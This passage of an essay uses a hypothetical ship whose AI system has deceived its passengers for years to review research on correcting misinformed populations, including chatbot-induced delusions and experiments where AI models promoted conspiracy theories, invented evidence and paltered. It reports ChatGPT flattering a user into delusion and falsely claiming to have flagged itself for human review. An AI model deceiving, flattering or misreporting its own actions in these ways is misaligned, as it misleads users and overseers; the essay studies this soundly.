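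Minorities of about a quarter of the group or more brought most of the others over to the new name, while smaller ones failed. In one comparison, a single additional person seems to have made the difference between failure and success. In an earlier computer model by Jierui Xie and colleagues (2011), the tipping point was much lower, at about 10 percent, for simulated people who change their opinion after hearing the other side often enough.

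Neither figure applies directly to the ship. The participants in Centola's groups had no reason to care which name won, while a passenger may have arranged nine years of her life around the old arrival date. But the operator has evidence that his side is right, which no one in Centola's groups could have had, because one name for a face is as good as another.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler came closer to the ship's problem in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021). They set up groups in which a shared habit gradually became harmful, but any member who abandoned it alone lost money. Many groups kept the habit. In 96 percent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon it. Most groups did abandon it when the experimenters helped members reach a common understanding of the benefits of changing.

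A quarter of the passengers would be 500 people, and a tenth would be 200. The forty operators are about 2 percent of everyone aboard, so even if they all accepted the star measurements, they would probably need to convince a few hundred passengers before the rest began to follow.

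## Do misinformed populations change their minds when other sources open?

The operator might hope to avoid most of this persuading by letting the passengers find out for themselves. He could open the shutters on the observation deck and leave a sextant and a printed star catalogue by the window. Researchers have tried something similar by giving people free access to news that their government blocked, and by paying people to watch a channel they disliked. Germany went through a much harsher version in 1945, when the Nazi state collapsed and its control of the media ended.

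When a new source opens, people may learn facts that the old source left out, stop trusting the old source, or change their values, such as what kind of government they want. People often confuse these changes, but they don't have to happen together. A passenger could learn that the ship turned and still trust the system about everything else, or lose all trust in it and still want to go to the old destination.

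### Free access in Beijing

China's government blocks many foreign websites, including those of the *New York Times* and the BBC. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens if the block disappears. Software that got around it cost at most about $25 a month at the time. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used such software. They randomly gave about two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription. They also encouraged about two-thirds, some with the software and some without, to read foreign news.

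The software alone changed very little. Only 55 percent of the students who got it without encouragement ever activated it. By comparison, 86 percent of students who won a free video streaming account activated it within a week. Active users of the software spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

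The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that described foreign news sites and explained how their coverage differed from the domestic press, but hardly anyone read more. For the next two, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Those who had activated the software now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site, while paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13. The students kept reading for more than a year after the quizzes stopped. When the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, became news in April 2016, their reading time rose to about two and a half times its usual level.

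#### Why so few looked

Fewer than 1 percent of the students were unaware of the censorship, so ignorance of it doesn't explain their lack of interest. Fear probably wasn't the main reason either, because a $2.50 prize would hardly persuade a frightened student to read banned news. Chen and Yang also checked whether students were afraid to answer honestly. They asked half directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any individual thought of the government. Both methods gave almost the same result, with about 69 percent not completely trusting it.

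Many students distrusted the government somewhat and knew that it was hiding news from them, but still didn't look for that news. Chen and Yang's main explanation is that the students thought foreign news would add little to what they already knew. Such a belief can last indefinitely because it stops people from testing it. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the window will show her something the map doesn't, and she would give up fifty hours of free time to learn it. Looking is then worth half an hour to her. If it takes an hour, she won't look, so she never sees anything that might raise her estimate.

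A small reward can break this circle. The newsletters told students where to look but had little effect until the quizzes gave them a reason to look, although Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look". An operator could offer an extra dessert to anyone who measures the angle between two stars, whatever the result, so that the reward doesn't depend on agreeing with him. Chen and Yang can't rule out other explanations for the continued reading, such as habit or the one-time effort of setting up the software.

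The system could also accidentally make passengers curious about the stars by closing a window they like to sit beside. When some of the students noticed in April 2016 that the censors had blocked *The Economist*, they spent more time on it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found something similar after China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014. Many users installed software to bypass the block and then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

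#### What the readers came to believe

By the end of the experiment, students with both the software and the encouragement answered 0.9 more questions correctly, on average, out of seven about recent censored events than students without the software. They did no better on events that the domestic press had covered. They trusted domestic media less and foreign media more, and were more likely to consider it important to live in a democracy. Their trust in the central government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 1.58 points lower than that of students who had not started reading foreign news. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to intend to apply to graduate schools abroad, up from 21.1 percent, but no more likely to report joining protests.

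Their views evidently changed because of the reading and not just the encouragement, since students who received the newsletters and quizzes without the software ended up much like those who received neither. Students who were most favourable to the government at the start changed more than the others, though they also had more room to change.

But foreign news didn't always make the students more accurate. At the end of the experiment, when the Shanghai stock index stood at about 3,155, the newly exposed students predicted that it would fall to 3,046 by the end of 2017. It rose to 3,307. They also overestimated American growth by more than the other students did. People who discover that a source has been too optimistic may overcorrect. A passenger who learns that the ship turned might also wrongly conclude that the air is running out.

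Students passed on only part of what they learned. If a student actively read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. People who haven't heard of an event don't know to ask about it, and people who know about it may wrongly assume that everyone else does too. Chen and Yang estimated that giving every student the software would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only about 3 percentage points. Also encouraging every student would raise the share by another 30 points, to 98 percent, partly because roommates would tell one another.

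Access to an outside source can even make people more content with the regime that misinforms them. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but those in a few areas, including Dresden, could not. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller concluded that West German television made East Germans more satisfied with the communist regime, probably because it entertained them. If passengers had an independent channel from Earth, many might use it to watch films.

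### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied people who were devoted to their news source, unlike the Beijing students, who had limited trust in their government's media. Using data from internet-connected televisions, they found households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and very little of its rivals. They recruited 763 people who were willing to watch CNN for pay. These viewers had been watching an average of 14 hours of Fox's evening programmes a week, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

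Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020, just before the presidential election. To be paid, participants had to answer quiz questions about the programmes. The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that participants got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average. Participants watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The table combines figures from Picot and Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* to show how they differed from the unpaid group afterwards.

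| Belief or attitude | Effect of a month of CNN |
| --- | --- |
| Other countries controlled the pandemic better than the US | 6 points more likely to believe it |
| Joe Biden would end police funding | 6 points less likely to believe it |
| Voting by mail | 7 points more likely to support it |
| Fox would report it if Donald Trump did something bad | 0.20 standard deviations more disagreement |
| Feelings toward Trump | 3 points colder |
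| Feelings toward CNN | No detectable change |
| Vote for president | No detectable change |

Part of the explanation is that the two channels reported different facts. In that month, CNN broadcast more than 21,000 words on Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, and Fox broadcast about 2,000. A Fox viewer might never have heard the arguments that CNN viewers found obvious. CNN also omitted some stories, such as Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

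The participants learned from CNN and became more suspicious of Fox without coming to like CNN better. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed either. Passengers may therefore be able to learn from an operator they still dislike, and he doesn't need to win an argument about the ship's politics first.

The effects seem to have faded once the payments stopped. Lempinen reports that two months later, participants had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and opinions. In *Yale Alumni Magazine*, Kalla more cautiously called the later data inconclusive but said many of the effects appeared to have dissipated. The experiment went through peer review and appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, according to the summary *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

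The Beijing students held their new views for much longer, probably in large part because they kept reading. The Fox viewers went back to Fox, which again told them which stories mattered. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media have power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". But the two groups also differed in age, politics and how strongly they had chosen their original source, so it isn't certain that continued exposure explains the difference.

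The Fox experiment may also make people seem easier to reach than they are, because it included only viewers who had agreed in advance to watch CNN for money. But the researchers did not forbid participants to watch Fox as well, and some may have recorded its programmes for later, which would have weakened the effect.

### Germany after the defeat

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the American occupiers replaced the Nazi press with newspapers they licensed. In early 1946 they showed *Die Todesmühlen* ("Death Mills"), a short film about the liberated concentration camps, in cinemas across their zone. From November 1945 to October 1946, an Allied court at Nuremberg tried leading Nazis, and the new press and radio covered the trial at length. The Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS) surveyed Germans in its zone throughout this period.

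In American polls of Germans during the Nuremberg trial, most people said that it had taught them something, most often about the camps. In October 1946 about 78 percent considered the trial fair. By 1950 only 38 percent did, though people presumably still remembered what they had learned about the camps.

The surveys also asked whether National Socialism had been a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out. In eleven OMGUS surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 percent called it a good idea badly carried out, 41 percent called it a bad idea and 12 percent had no opinion. In 1947, after the film, the trial and two years of new newspapers, an average of 52 percent called it a good idea badly carried out. That was two points higher than in 1945, according to OMGUS's *Trends in German Public Opinion*.

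A person could believe everything in the film and still give that answer, by blaming the crimes on how the Nazis carried out their ideas. Someone else might have hated the war but been thinking of the motorways and full employment of the 1930s. Some people also excused Hitler himself. *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) reports that 32 percent blamed his advisers for his acts, 25 percent blamed Hitler and 37 percent blamed both. Passengers who accept that the ship turned might similarly call the system a good idea badly supervised, and blame the operators.

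We can't tell from these surveys how much the film, the trial or the newspapers contributed, because all three reached people at about the same time and nobody assigned them at random. Germans had also just lost a war. They could see the ruined cities, their leaders were dead or in prison, and the occupiers controlled jobs and food. Military defeat probably discredited the Nazi government's promises of victory more than any newspaper did. Hunger may have pushed opinion the other way in 1947 by making the years before the war look better. Because the occupiers were asking the questions, some people probably hid their sympathy for the Nazis, so the true share of sympathizers may have been higher.

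Most Germans in 1945 could see their country's defeat in the street. The ship's passengers would see nothing comparable, because the lights would stay on and breakfast would arrive as usual the morning after the disclosure. Until the food runs short, they will have to rely on measurements. The Japanese immigrants in Brazil who denied Japan's defeat were also far from the ruins.

### People who grew up with the old source

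In August 1947, 68 percent of Germans under 30 called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out, according to Merritt and Merritt. They and supporters of a liberal party were among the groups most likely to say this. The oldest of the under-30s were 15 when Hitler took power in 1933, so they had all spent much or all of their youth under his government.

The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth investigated whether such an upbringing has lifelong effects. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), they used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 Germans answered questions about Jews. People who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Among them, the share of committed antisemites, who gave extreme answers to a set of questions, was two to three times as high as in the population overall.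 People born in the 1920s and 1930s also had more negative attitudes on average. These differences remained at least fifty years after Nazi rule ended, though people had since lived with a free press or, in East Germany, under a different dictatorship.

Old age can't easily explain this, because people born before the 1920s were even older but less antisemitic. The war could be part of the explanation, since these generations also lived through it at a particular age. But the effect of a Nazi childhood was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, which suggests the propaganda worked best when it agreed with what parents and neighbours already thought. Even in the most affected generations, committed antisemites were a minority.

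This is worrying for children born after the ship turned, but the comparison has limits. People can fit antisemitism to almost any fact, whereas a star measurement directly contradicts the map. A nine-year-old has also had less time than her parents to plan a life at the old destination, so she may find it easier to accept a new one.

Older Germans could remember a time before the Nazis, when newspapers disagreed with one another. The adults on the ship remember such a time too, but their memories also support the false map, because the ship really was on the old course when they boarded. Their advantage over the children is that they know what it is like to check one source against another. A child whose teacher, doctor and storyteller have all been the same system may not see why anyone would want a second source, so teaching her to use the sextant may do more good than telling her the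 ship's position.

### Propaganda that can answer back

A newspaper or television channel gives everyone much the same message. Fox didn't know which of its viewers were being paid $15 an hour to watch CNN, so it couldn't contact them to rebut what they had seen. The Chinese government could block a website, but it didn't talk individually with each student who had read about the Panama Papers. The ship's system can see each person who visits the window and talk to them before they get back to their cabin. It can ask which star bothered them and offer an explanation that fits their doubt.

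People in the Beijing and American experiments therefore faced a weaker persuader than the ship's system. Broockman and Kalla found their clearest effects three days after the payments ended, before Fox had much time to win its viewers back. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can out-persuade expert humans, but no experiment has given people an outside source while an AI system that knows them well argues against that source.

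Unlike the students in Beijing, the passengers also don't know that anyone is hiding anything from them. Nearly all the students knew about censorship and had in some sense already taken it into account when they decided that foreign news wasn't worth the trouble. Learning that the system alters messages could make the passengers far more curious than the students were, but most of them would ask the system about it first.

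## Can another AI system do the convincing?

The ship's system can talk with two thousand passengers at once, while an operator can talk with only one. Suppose an engineer finds an old tablet holding an AI model that has never connected to the ship's network. The operators could give this model the star measurements and let it answer every passenger's objections, day and night. Something like this has already worked on a small scale. At least one man used a chatbot to find out that another chatbot had misled him, and experimenters have used AI models to undo false beliefs that an AI model had created minutes earlier.

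### A man between two chatbots

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had used ChatGPT for years to write emails and find recipes. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked it what the number really was. Only 36 messages later, according to Milton (2026) in *Man vs. Machine*, ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil". It then convinced him that he had invented a new mathematics in which numbers change over time, and that this mathematics could break the encryption banks and governments rely on. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the exchange lasted 300 hours over about three weeks.

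Brooks was not especially gullible. The *New York Times* counted more than 50 times in 21 days that he asked the chatbot for a reality check, and each time it reassured him. His brother told him to snap out of it, and Brooks began to play down the project around him. When Brooks told ChatGPT about this, it wrote a long message explaining why his brother thought he was deluded and arguing that his brother was wrong.

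At the chatbot's urging, he warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other authorities that their codes were no longer safe. Almost nobody replied. At first the silence frightened him, because ChatGPT had said a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street for a black van. Later he wrote to dozens of junior researchers about a message from aliens he thought he had decoded, and they didn't answer either. He could understand why a famous astronomer might ignore him, but not why everyone would. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he began to doubt his beliefs when no one responded.

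Brooks had already taken his theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, about a week earlier. Gemini answered that he would have one of the greatest minds in history if the theory worked, which gave him some comfort. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally how likely it was that someone who had made such a discovery with ChatGPT's help was wrong. Gemini now put the chance that the discovery was real at "approaching 0%" and suggested that ChatGPT was mirroring its user's excitement. According to Milton, Brooks spent the next half hour copying each chatbot's replies into the other, until he could no longer deny what Gemini told him. ChatGPT then admitted that none of it was real.

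Gemini probably gave Brooks a better answer on 24 May because he asked a neutral question in a chat that contained none of the earlier flattery. When the *New York Times* gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of his conversation with ChatGPT and let them carry on, both continued the delusion much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's better answer therefore doesn't show that it was more honest than ChatGPT.

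Later tests also suggest that a long history can draw a chatbot into a user's delusion, though some models resist better than others. 404 Media describes a study that compared chatbots at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns of a conversation with a simulated user who was losing touch with reality. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. *DelusionEval* (2026) used 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still showed behavior typical of these spirals.

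The operators might want to load nine years of the ship's log onto the tablet so that it can answer detailed questions. These results suggest that they should first see what it concludes from the star measurements alone, because a model that has just read nine years of entries about the old course may continue the log's account.

Gemini could answer that Brooks was almost certainly wrong without working through his mathematics, because amateurs who claim to have broken modern encryption nearly always are. The same reasoning could count against the operator if an AI model knows nothing about the ship. If a passenger asks the tablet how likely it is that a machine has deceived two thousand people about their course for nine years, the tablet might well answer that the chance is close to zero.

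### An apology that contained new falsehoods

When ChatGPT admitted that it had misled him, Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It told him it had, and that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the whole exchange and found that this was also false. ChatGPT cannot start a human review and has no access to the system that flags troubling conversations to the company, according to Futurism.

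Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how its systems worked. Nolan reports that the chatbot insisted so convincingly that Adler asked the company whether the chatbot had gained this ability since he left, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Brooks badly wanted to hear that somebody would take his complaint seriously, and the chatbot may have falsely assured him of this for the same reason that it had earlier called him a genius, rather than because it planned to deceive him.

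A confession from the ship's system could go the same way. The system might admit the turn and then announce that it has restored the true map, when the new map is also false. The passengers would be most inclined to believe it then, because it would have just told them something painful and true.

Brooks also complained to OpenAI himself. Adler found that OpenAI's replies were largely generic and gave advice about personalisation settings, although one support worker acknowledged a critical failure in the company's safeguards. Adler then ran OpenAI's own safety tools on more than 200 of the chatbot's messages to Brooks. By Milton's account, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86 percent of them and flattered him as unique in 91 percent. Software could therefore have detected the problem while it was happening, without having to persuade anyone. But its warnings would help only if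 somebody outside the conversation read them and acted.

### What freed other people

Brooks helped start a support group run by the Human Line, a Canadian organisation for people harmed by chatbots. It has around 200 members. Some have been through a spiral themselves, and others have a partner or child in one. Their stories suggest several ways out, most of which did not involve a second chatbot.

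*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes how Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter, stopped believing ChatGPT after its predictions failed. It told her that she would meet her soulmate at a bench in a nature reserve on 27 April 2025. She visited beforehand and found no bench, so the chatbot moved the meeting to a nearby beach. Nobody came. It apologised, then told her that her soulmate hadn't been ready, and she kept believing. It next named a bookstore in Los Angeles and an exact time, 3:14 p.m. on 24 May. When nobody came there either, she stopped believing. The chatbot could explain away the first failure, but after the second, its excuses had become evidence against it. The operator's six-month prediction about the star could likewise need a second round before it convinces some passengers.

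Other people recognised themselves in someone else's story. James, a man in New York State, had spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI because he believed it was alive. He was still working on this when he read about Brooks, and within a few paragraphs he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me". Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes Chad Nicholls, a software engineer who had believed for six months that he and ChatGPT were teaching AI models empathy. He saw Brooks on television and noticed that the chatbot had made very similar claims to both of them.

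Nicholls's reaction makes sense in terms of probability. If he really were the only person qualified to make his discovery, it would be an odd coincidence for the same chatbot to tell a recruiter in Canada that he was uniquely important too. If the chatbot flatters everyone, that is what we would expect. The passengers couldn't learn much about the arrival date by comparing what the system told them, since the date is the same for everyone, but they could learn something if it has privately told hundreds of them that they are the person it trusts most.

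Contact with practical people helped Joe Alary, who believed that an AI companion was leading him to a grand theory of physics. A stay in a psychiatric ward didn't change his mind. He hired programmers to build on his work, and when they opened his file, they discovered that he had been saving over it every day and that it contained only meaningless fragments of code. He deleted everything without the programmers needing to argue with him about physics.

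Relatives often noticed the problem early but were less successful at ending it. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and gradually come to treat the chatbot as an authority. A poster on the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), lists rejecting family members' concerns as a recurring theme. A man in the Human Line group who goes by Dex is divorcing his wife, who believes she speaks with spirits through ChatGPT, and he is still looking for a way to get through to her. Tom Millar, who thought he had found a new theory of the Big Bang, realized it was nonsense only after his wife had left him.

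The group's moderators told Harrison Dupré that they have most success with people who already have doubts. Some members relapse and come back a few days later. Beliefs about mathematics or science are easier to break than spiritual ones, because someone can disprove them. That is encouraging for the operator, whose dispute is about where the ship is. But for every email Brooks gets from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from someone who insists that he was never deluded and should have kept going.

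These stories come almost entirely from people who got out and then went looking for others, so they can't show how often any of these methods works. They do suggest that Brooks went to Gemini at a good moment. He did so on his own, after days of silence from everyone he had warned had made him start to doubt. A passenger who is still certain the map is right would have no reason to pick up the tablet.

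Some people also kept using chatbots after they lost their false beliefs. Small still uses them, with rules of her own. One of the people in the Stanford interviews said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one user realised that the chatbot might have lied, then told it that a true friend "wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". The passengers would have an even stronger reason to keep talking to the ship's system, because it runs the air supply.

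### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) led many researchers to take seriously the idea that AI could correct false beliefs. In the experiment, about 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model then argued against those reasons in a short written conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was about the same two months later.

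Follow-up experiments found that the conversations with the AI model worked mainly because of facts and evidence, and that they also worked when participants thought they were talking with a human expert. Many psychologists had thought that facts would make little difference, because people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy a need, such as the need to feel special. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have a detailed question about how steel behaves in a fire. An AI model can answer it in seconds, while most people who try to argue with him can't.

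If the effect comes from evidence, AI persuasion might favour the truth, since true claims have more evidence behind them. The 2024 experiment couldn't test this, because its AI argued only against the theories.

### The same machine arguing the other way

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which an AI model argued for a conspiracy theory with some people and against one with others. The 3,996 participants were American adults. Each named a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to hear arguments for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages, and a typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Separate fact-checking found that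 about 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments were false.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points when GPT-4o argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when GPT-4o argued for it, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, GPT-4o had its safeguards in place but promoted the theories just as readily, and belief rose by 11.9 points.

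Arguing for the truth did produce more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. The AI's falsehoods persuaded many people that a theory might be true, while its arguments against a theory led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

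Participants who heard misleading arguments for their theory also rated the arguments as stronger and more informative, and the AI as less adversarial, than those who heard arguments against it. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments, keeping only conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, the ratings and trust were slightly higher among people who had heard arguments against their theory. The misleading AI's advantage may therefore not be reliable. Neither result shows that people trusted an AI less because it had just misled them.

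#### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This reduced the rise in belief from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

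Even so, the honest-sounding version still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Only 5.9 percent of its claims supporting them were clearly untrue, down from 22.8 percent in the second experiment, but it could still choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have explained them. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering, and fact-checkers have trouble with it because the statements are true. The real people in this experiment showed the same weakness that Chandra and colleagues had found in their simulated users.

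The ship's system could palter for years, misleading passengers with statements that may all be true. For example, it could tell a passenger that sextants are difficult to use, that the engineer who measured the stars has made mistakes before, and that starlight bends when it passes through thick glass.

#### Four models and one refusal

The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced AI models at the time. The researchers again gave the models permission to invent evidence and left each developer's safeguards in place. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for the theory.

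| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Clearly false claims | Change in belief (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so the people it was supposed to persuade came to believe the theory less. A developer can evidently build a capable model that is hard to use for this kind of deception, but three of the four companies had not. Among the three models that followed their instructions, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. The models differed in many other ways, though, so this is only weak evidence about whether lying helps.

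The fourth experiment also measured what people would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. People were still reluctant to endorse an unusual claim publicly after an AI had made them more inclined to believe it. The operator's claim is also unusual, so the tablet might lead many passengers to suspect privately that the ship has turned, but they might still not mention it to each other at breakfast.

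### Undoing the damage with another conversation

It would have been unethical to leave the participants believing what the AI had told them. After the ratings, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, whose task was to find and rebut each false claim. It had the full transcript of the earlier conversation, including the researchers' instructions to the misleading AI.

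In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below the start. One participant described a theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in it at 49. That rating rose to 99 after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

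In the second experiment, GPT-4o misled people, and a new copy of GPT-4o with different instructions corrected them. People who had just learned that an AI had deceived them were willing to change their minds again when another copy of the same model prompted them. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also gave the correcting conversation to people who had heard arguments against their theory, and the effect of those arguments remained. So the correction didn't simply reverse whatever change had come before it.

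The experiments can't show how much of this effect came from the AI, because participants read the notice before the conversation and rated their belief only after both, and no group received the notice alone. Much of the effect may have come from the researchers telling participants that the AI had probably lied. In the experiments on human debriefing, a notice that named the particular false claim was far more effective than a general one, and the AI may have helped mainly by naming every false claim in every conversation.

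### When little evidence is available

Old conspiracy theories are easy for an AI model to argue against because it can learn from decades of rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do as well just after an event, when little is known. They ran one experiment within eleven days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who suspected a conspiracy.

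Some participants talked with an AI model that tried to reduce their suspicion. Others read a list of 15 established facts, and a third group debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversation about the event lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the pet debate in both experiments, and by about 6 points compared with the list of facts.

In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts than it does with older theories. It more often advised people to wait for better information, consult credible sources and ask themselves what would change their minds. An AI on the ship's side could use the same advice against the operator, and although waiting to know more is reasonable after a shooting, it is dangerous when food is running out.

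The evidence on how long the effects lasted is mixed, partly because the follow-up surveys asked about other events. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump. The odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth about this incident were about half as high among participants who had talked with the AI as among the others. About a month after the Kirk experiment, participants who had talked with the AI were just as suspicious as the others about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in well-known conspiracy theories, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the team adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

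In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. The most likely reason is that the killing happened after the model's training ended. The tablet would have a similar gap in its knowledge. Its training ended before the ship left, so it learned only about a voyage to the old destination, and it may tell passengers with complete confidence that they are still heading there.

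### From ten minutes to nine years

The corrections in these experiments worked well, and they are the closest anyone has come to the task the operators might give the tablet. But almost everything about the setting made correction easier.

The researchers excluded anyone with a firm opinion from the experiments with both kinds of argument, so the participants were undecided at the start. They had believed the AI's story for only a few minutes when it was corrected, and had not yet planned anything around it, told a friend or defended it to a sceptic. Most passengers are sure of the arrival date, have lived by it for nine years and hear it from everyone they know. The 2024 experiment shows that AI can also make committed believers less sure, but by less than would be needed here. A 20 percent reduction would leave a passenger who was 95 percent sure of the old course still 76 percent sure.

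The correcting AI could also read every word of the deception and the instructions behind it. Nothing aboard could provide the tablet with the system's nine years of conversations or a statement of what the system was trying to achieve, so the tablet would have to work from the star measurements and whatever the passengers remembered.

The participants had no reason to fear the correcting AI, either. They knew they were in a study, the researchers had vouched for the correction, and nothing would happen to them if it was wrong. On the ship, the tablet belongs to the people making the accusation, and a passenger who has just accepted that one machine deceived her may distrust every other machine.

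Finally, the misleading AI did not respond during the correction, whereas the ship's system would argue back. The nearest real example of such an exchange is the half hour Brooks spent copying messages between two chatbots, which ended with ChatGPT conceding to the one that was right. But ChatGPT had no goal that conceding would set back. The ship's system has kept up its story for nine years because the story serves its goal, and it may never concede.

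### Should the operators use it?

The best reason to use the tablet is that it could keep up with the ship's system, which can answer everyone at once. If all forty operators accepted the measurements and divided the passengers among themselves, spending an hour with each, every operator would work 50 hours, which is tiring but possible. If only three accepted them, each would need more than 650 hours, and the ship's system would be talking to all the passengers in the meantime. The tablet would also respond calmly to a passenger who raised the same objection for the fifth time. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so the tablet might be most persuasive to the passengers who trust the ship's system most.

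A passenger could object that being convinced by the tablet would give her no evidence about whether the ship had turned. Suppose the tablet argues for whatever the operators tell it to, so that an hour with it would convince her with probability 0.6 whether or not the ship had turned. The likelihood ratio is then one. If she notices afterwards that she has become convinced, that fact alone gives her no reason to stay convinced.

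A model that refuses to argue for falsehoods would be better evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theories in 21.4 percent of its conversations. If the tablet argued for a false claim that often, and always argued for a true one when asked, it would be about 4.7 times as likely to argue that the ship had turned if the ship really had. A passenger who had put the chance of a turn at 1 percent should then raise it to about 4.5 percent. Even that increase is justified only if the tablet can tell which claim is true. GPT-5.2 could recognise false theories about the Moon landings because people have written so much about them, but the tablet's only information about the ship's course is what the operators have typed into it.

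The passengers could test how much the tablet's arguments depend on its instructions. Two of them could give it the same measurements, with one telling it to argue that the ship has turned and the other telling it to argue that the ship is on course. If it makes an equally good case both times, they should ignore its opinion.

Passengers persuaded by an AI may not stay persuaded. This weakens an objection some operators will raise, that it hardly matters whether the persuader would have worked equally well for a lie, since the ship really has turned and the food really will run out. In the experiments, an AI raised people's belief by more than 13 points and another lowered it by more than 19, within about a quarter of an hour. A passenger persuaded by the tablet may change her mind back after an evening with the ship's system, which is also persuasive and has more information about her. The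 experiments by Costello and colleagues had to stop after one correction, so nobody knows where people end up when both sides keep talking.

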